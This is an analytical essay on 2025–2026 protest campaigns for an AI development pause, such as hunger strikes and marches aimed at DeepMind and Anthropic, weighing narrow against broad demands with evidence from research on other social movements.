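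How much credit the protest deserves for the question depends on how likely someone was to ask it anyway. Suppose a Davos interviewer had a 40% chance of asking it without the strike or the film, and the two together raised that chance to 50%. Then, given that someone did ask, the chance that the protest made the difference is 20% (0.1 ÷ 0.5). If the protest instead raised the chance from 5% to 15%, the figure is about 67%. These numbers are made up, but the first set seems closer to the truth, because people had been debating coordinated pauses since at least 2023 and Hassabis was already known for objecting that the others wouldn't stop.

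The case for influence on Anthropic is much weaker. Reichstadter had demanded that the company stop regardless of its rivals, and five months later it abandoned its existing promise to pause on those terms. Its new promises, which depended on what competitors did, came out in February, before Trazzi's first march, so the march can't have inspired them.

Anthropic had other reasons for its June statement, and it published them at length. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a standard test of how much its models could speed up the code for training a small AI model, the speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. The first reason Amodei gave in September for changing his mind was that progress had sped up since roughly the summer. These developments,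 along with the July break-in at Hugging Face, would have worried AI executives even without the hunger strike.

Protests could still plausibly have had a more diffuse effect by making talk of a pause seem more normal to employees and journalists. That effect would be very hard to separate from everything else that happened in 2026.

The narrower claim about Hassabis could be settled fairly easily. Chang or her producers could say where the question came from. DeepMind's press staff would know whether they had prepared him for it, and whether the strike or the film was the reason. Employees could say whether he had seen the film or discussed it with them. If he gave the same answer in an interview before September 2025, the protest did not change his mind, though it could still have prompted Chang to ask.

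## Narrow or broad: how advocates choose what to ask for

Within days of starting his fast, Trazzi was defending it online to people who shared his fears about AI. The most detailed criticism came from Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate who admired the strikers' courage but wished they hadn't started. Samin thought AI companies would never give in to a few outsiders. He argued that a hunger strike works by making its target look like a villain for refusing, and that the public does not learn why AI might be dangerous from seeing someone fast. He also urged the strikers not to risk their lives.

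Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter's strike, and Samin agreed. Trazzi said he had not cast Hassabis as a villain, and that his request was reasonable given Hassabis's earlier public statements about AI safety. Samin answered that a hunger strike is the wrong tool for anyone who doesn't want a villain. He also wrote that the other major companies were "vanishingly unlikely" to halt unless the US government told them to, so a promise from DeepMind would only make its position known. He suggested asking the companies to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

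Another commenter, who was sceptical of hunger strikes, thought this missed the point. They argued that DeepMind could accept the demand while giving up almost nothing, because the other companies wouldn't agree, and that this would still be good publicity for people who want a pause. Someone else hoped that if one chief executive responded, the silent ones would look bad. Samin doubted it, but conceded that an answer from Hassabis might lead a journalist to question Amodei.

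Only Samin's point about governments is purely about the ask, the specific action a campaign demands of a named target. His worries about villains and the strikers' health would apply to a fast for any demand, and would have disappeared if Trazzi had made the same request in a letter. The weakness of a few outsiders concerns both the ask and the tactic, because people with little leverage need to ask for something easy to grant. Trazzi did, but he paired the request with a tactic that implies blame and emergency, which made it more awkward for Hassabis to say yes.

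Samin was right that DeepMind's promise would probably never have taken effect. The publicity argument is also weaker than it sounds, since a promise that everyone knows will require nothing of the company is not much of a win. However, Samin's alternative has a similar problem, because executives can ask for a government halt and keep racing while they wait. Amodei and Altman called for government intervention in the pace of AI development in September 2026, and Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, noted that the US government had yet to answer them.

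### The case for a narrow ask

A narrow ask names a person who can grant it and an action that the person either takes or doesn't. This makes it easier to notice when the person doesn't respond. Supporters can also agree on the ask without sharing the same view of the future.

A narrow ask persuaded the novelist Robin Sloan to join Trazzi's San Francisco march in July 2026. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he would have stayed away from a march organised around the "diffuse concept" that AI is bad, but came because the protesters had an objective that someone could conceivably meet. He already favoured a pause, so the narrow ask influenced his decision to march rather than his opinion.

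Trazzi counted 13 groups in the coalition behind that march, and he quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from "random anti-data-center-type groups". The earlier march, in March, had included people from PauseAI, whose goal goes well beyond a conditional promise. So organisations with different aims could support the same demand. It is less clear that the demand drew them, since someone angry about a data centre might have marched behind almost any banner critical of AI companies.

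Sloan's report also points to a risk that a company could easily relieve pressure by issuing a hedged forecast, which sympathetic marchers may read as near agreement. Sloan quoted Anthropic's June statement and noticed its extra clauses, but still thought it reflected the spirit of the marchers' demand. Trazzi did not accept the same statement as a commitment.

### The case for a broad ask

PauseAI and Stop AI ask for what they think would prevent a catastrophe. At a 2026 conference in Washington, PauseAI US trained volunteers to lobby Congress for a global treaty halting frontier AI development. The group scheduled meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty people. The volunteers were also to ask for public statements about the risk of extinction. If an office wouldn't go that far, they could make a narrower request, that it support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from a Republican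 and a Democratic senator.

Stop AI goes further, with demands that no executive could meet through a carefully worded interview answer. For a protest in July 2025, it called on the US government to close OpenAI and every other company trying to build AGI, and to "permanently ban" work on the technology.

A treaty also addresses competition with China, which a promise by American companies does not. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner who spoke at the conference, said a hostile congressional staffer asked him whether he was one of the "idiots who want China to win". Leahy said he replied that a unilateral pause would obviously be dumb and that the answer was to negotiate, as in the Cold War. By his account, the staffer was at least taken aback.

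Some advocates value a broad ask even if nobody grants it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a forum essay, argues that a pause should be a serious option even if governments finally adopt a different policy. The theory is that people who hear a demand repeatedly come to see it as less extreme, which gives politicians more room to act. Politicians had moved somewhat in that direction by September 2026, when US lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that the ban would be permanent and that a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry. The proposal is only a bill, and it may not have resulted from protesters' demands, but it shows that a very broad ask can find sponsors.

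The argument against an early, broad ask is that it could use up political goodwill. Carl Shulman, who researches AI risk, has said that a pause would do more good later, when AI is closer to being dangerous, and that an early one would be "quite far down the list" of things he would ask of policymakers. He was more supportive of a binding agreement among the great powers. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, rejected the idea that society gets only one chance at a pause, writing that "to get a pause at any time you have to start asking now."

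Elmore is probably right that campaigners can't time a demand precisely, and people have to hear of an idea before they can support it. But her point supports talking about a pause more than demanding one immediately. A campaign could spend years making the case for a treaty that takes effect when AI systems reach some agreed level of ability, and Shulman's objection would then mostly no longer apply.

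Another way to broaden a campaign is to address more of the public's worries. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters' views of AI were more negative, on balance, than their views of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The article suggests that concerns about job loss, cyberattacks and surveillance could attract people who would not join over the risk of extinction. The movement would be larger, but its members might settle for a job-protection law.

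### Other asks and what came of them

A week before Trazzi began his fast, PauseAI UK made a much smaller demand of the same company. Its members had emailed their MPs, and on 29 August 2025 it released an open letter to Hassabis from a cross-party group of 60 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories accused Google of breaking international pledges by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without details of its safety testing, and asked it to clarify its commitment.

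In response to the campaign, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Google, which had not answered an earlier press question on this point, added that it had shared the model only after the release. The admission didn't slow AI development, but it gave campaigners a specific fact to use the next time Google launched a model.

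In September 2026, the campaigners turned to local government. Trazzi gave two days' notice of a march to San Francisco's City Hall to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. On the day of the march, Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters. Sloan had put the crowd in July in the low hundreds. The short notice may explain most of the difference.

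Stop AI had been moving the same way. One of its organisers, a former City College professor named Kaufmyn, said of the city's legislators that "they're the ones that need to stop those companies", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Officials, unlike protesters, can compel a company to act. But a city's power over this industry is doubtful. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in San Francisco but train their models in data centres elsewhere, so a local ban might only make them relocate some office staff.

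Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic combines very small and very large demands. Of the eight conditions on his list, Anthropic could meet two on its own, one by issuing the product warning and the other by halting its AI research and lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet two more, by ratifying a treaty or by using executive powers in California or Washington to stop AI systems from improving themselves. Nobody could grant the other four, which are a decision by Callender that his time would be better spent elsewhere, a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours, and a decline in his health past limits he has set.

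The product warning is a good narrow demand. Anyone could check whether Anthropic had added it, and as TechSpot noted, the company had already given investors a similar warning in its share prospectus. Callender plans to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agrees. But his long list of demands makes his position harder to report. TechSpot put the warning in its headline, while *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) led with the demand that Anthropic stop work on self-improving AI. A company that wanted to respond would also have to guess which condition mattered most. Anthropic did not immediately comment to Davis, and Callender was still fasting on 2 December 2026, according to Pho.

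| Ask | Who could grant it | Cost to them | Can outsiders check it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that DeepMind will halt if the others agree to | Hassabis | Small unless the others agree | The statement, yes; the halt, only with inspection | He voiced a personal opinion at Davos |
| Clarify safety-testing commitments | Google | Small | Yes | Google disclosed when it had shared the model |
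| Declare an emergency and enforce a local pause | San Francisco's mayor and supervisors | Large | The declaration, yes; the pause, with difficulty | About two dozen people attended the rally |
| Put "AI might kill everyone" on every product | Anthropic | Moderate, mostly to its image | Yes | No immediate comment |
| Agree a treaty halting frontier AI | Governments | Very large | Only with inspection | Congressional staff took meetings |

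The least demanding and most easily checked request got the clearest result, though the letter that made it also had the support of 60 parliamentarians, which none of the fasts had. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who was asking.

### What research on other movements suggests

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied a sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and recorded whether each one won new advantages for the people it represented. Only one of the 16 groups that wanted to remove or replace their opponents won any (6%), compared with 25 of the other 37 (68%). Groups with a single issue also did better than groups with several.

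Stop AI's call to close OpenAI resembles the demands that usually failed, because meeting it would put the group's opponent out of business. A conditional pause or PauseAI's treaty would not, since the companies could keep selling their existing models. Gamson's other finding supports focused demands more than modest ones, because a permanent ban is also a single issue. But his groups mostly challenged employers and governments in a very different America, and those that wanted to destroy their opponents probably differed from the rest in many ways besides their goals.

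In *The Weakness of Organization* (1980), Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data and concluded that a group's organisation and tactics made little difference to whether it succeeded. Its goals did matter, and success tended to come during national crises. If that holds for AI, campaigners should have a demand ready for the next incident like the Hugging Face break-in, when governments may suddenly want to act.

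Experiments on factions within a movement bear on whether Stop AI helps or hurts people with milder demands. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

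Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the British public before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway (*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, 2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. The change was small, and the survey had no comparison group unexposed to the protest.

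These results are evidence against the idea that demanding a permanent ban will, by itself, make a conditional pause look reasonable. Stop AI's blockades might have that effect, but a hunger strike mainly harms the striker, so it is unclear whether the public would see it as radical in the same way. The effect also depends on people telling the two factions apart. In September 2025, several headlines attributed the same demand to Trazzi and Reichstadter, which would have left readers with no moderate to prefer. The participants in these studies were also members of the public, whereas Trazzi was trying to persuade one executive.

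Campaigns for farm animals are a closer match because they press named companies for specific promises. The best-known demand is that a food company stop buying eggs from caged hens by a given date. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups that campaigns for these promises, reported in 2023 that, by its own count, companies had met 89% of the cage-free commitments due by the end of 2022. In *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent*, Saulius Šimčikas (2019) estimated that these campaigns and similar ones for meat chickens were highly cost-effective, though his wide range reflects how uncertain such estimates are.

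This record supports asks like PauseAI UK's, which a company can meet alone at modest cost while campaigners monitor its compliance. It is much less informative about a conditional pause. A supermarket can change the eggs it sells even if its rivals don't, and customers will barely notice the difference in price. A lab's promise to pause takes effect only if its rivals join, and the lab would then lose a large part of its business. Trazzi's demand also lacked a deadline, which animal campaigners rely on to show that a company is late.

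Research on protest is of limited help here because most of it concerns large crowds, not one or two people outside an office. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a discussion of Reichstadter's fast, one commenter who had reviewed the evidence gave about a 90% probability that large nonviolent protests are effective, but was very uncertain whether this extended to hunger strikes.

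### Questions to put to a proposed ask

An advocate could start with a rough estimate of how likely the target is to agree and how much good it would do. Suppose a narrow ask has a 20% chance of success and is worth 1 unit, while a broad one has a 0.5% chance and is worth 50. Their expected values are 0.2 and 0.25, which is close to a tie, and nobody knows the real probabilities well enough to choose on that basis. More practical questions may help:

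1. **Can the person named grant it alone?** Hassabis could make a statement alone, but he could not deliver a joint halt, and a city may be unable to deliver even a local one.
2. **What is the weakest answer that would seem to satisfy it?** Campaigners can write that answer themselves before the company does. If "we expect that we would" sounds like a yes, the ask should specify a signed commitment and a date.
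3. **How would an outsider know, a year later, whether the target had kept its word?** A product warning is easy to see, while a halt to training inside a private data centre is not.
4. **Would a journalist get it right in one line?** Trazzi's condition disappeared from several headlines, and Callender has eight conditions competing for one.
5. **Does the tactic suit the ask?** Risking one's life for a sentence that costs the speaker almost nothing is hard to justify, and it makes a friendly answer harder to give.
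6. **What will the campaign ask for after a yes?** PauseAI UK could follow an admission about late testing by asking for earlier testing. After a conditional promise from one lab, the natural next step is to take the same wording to its rivals.
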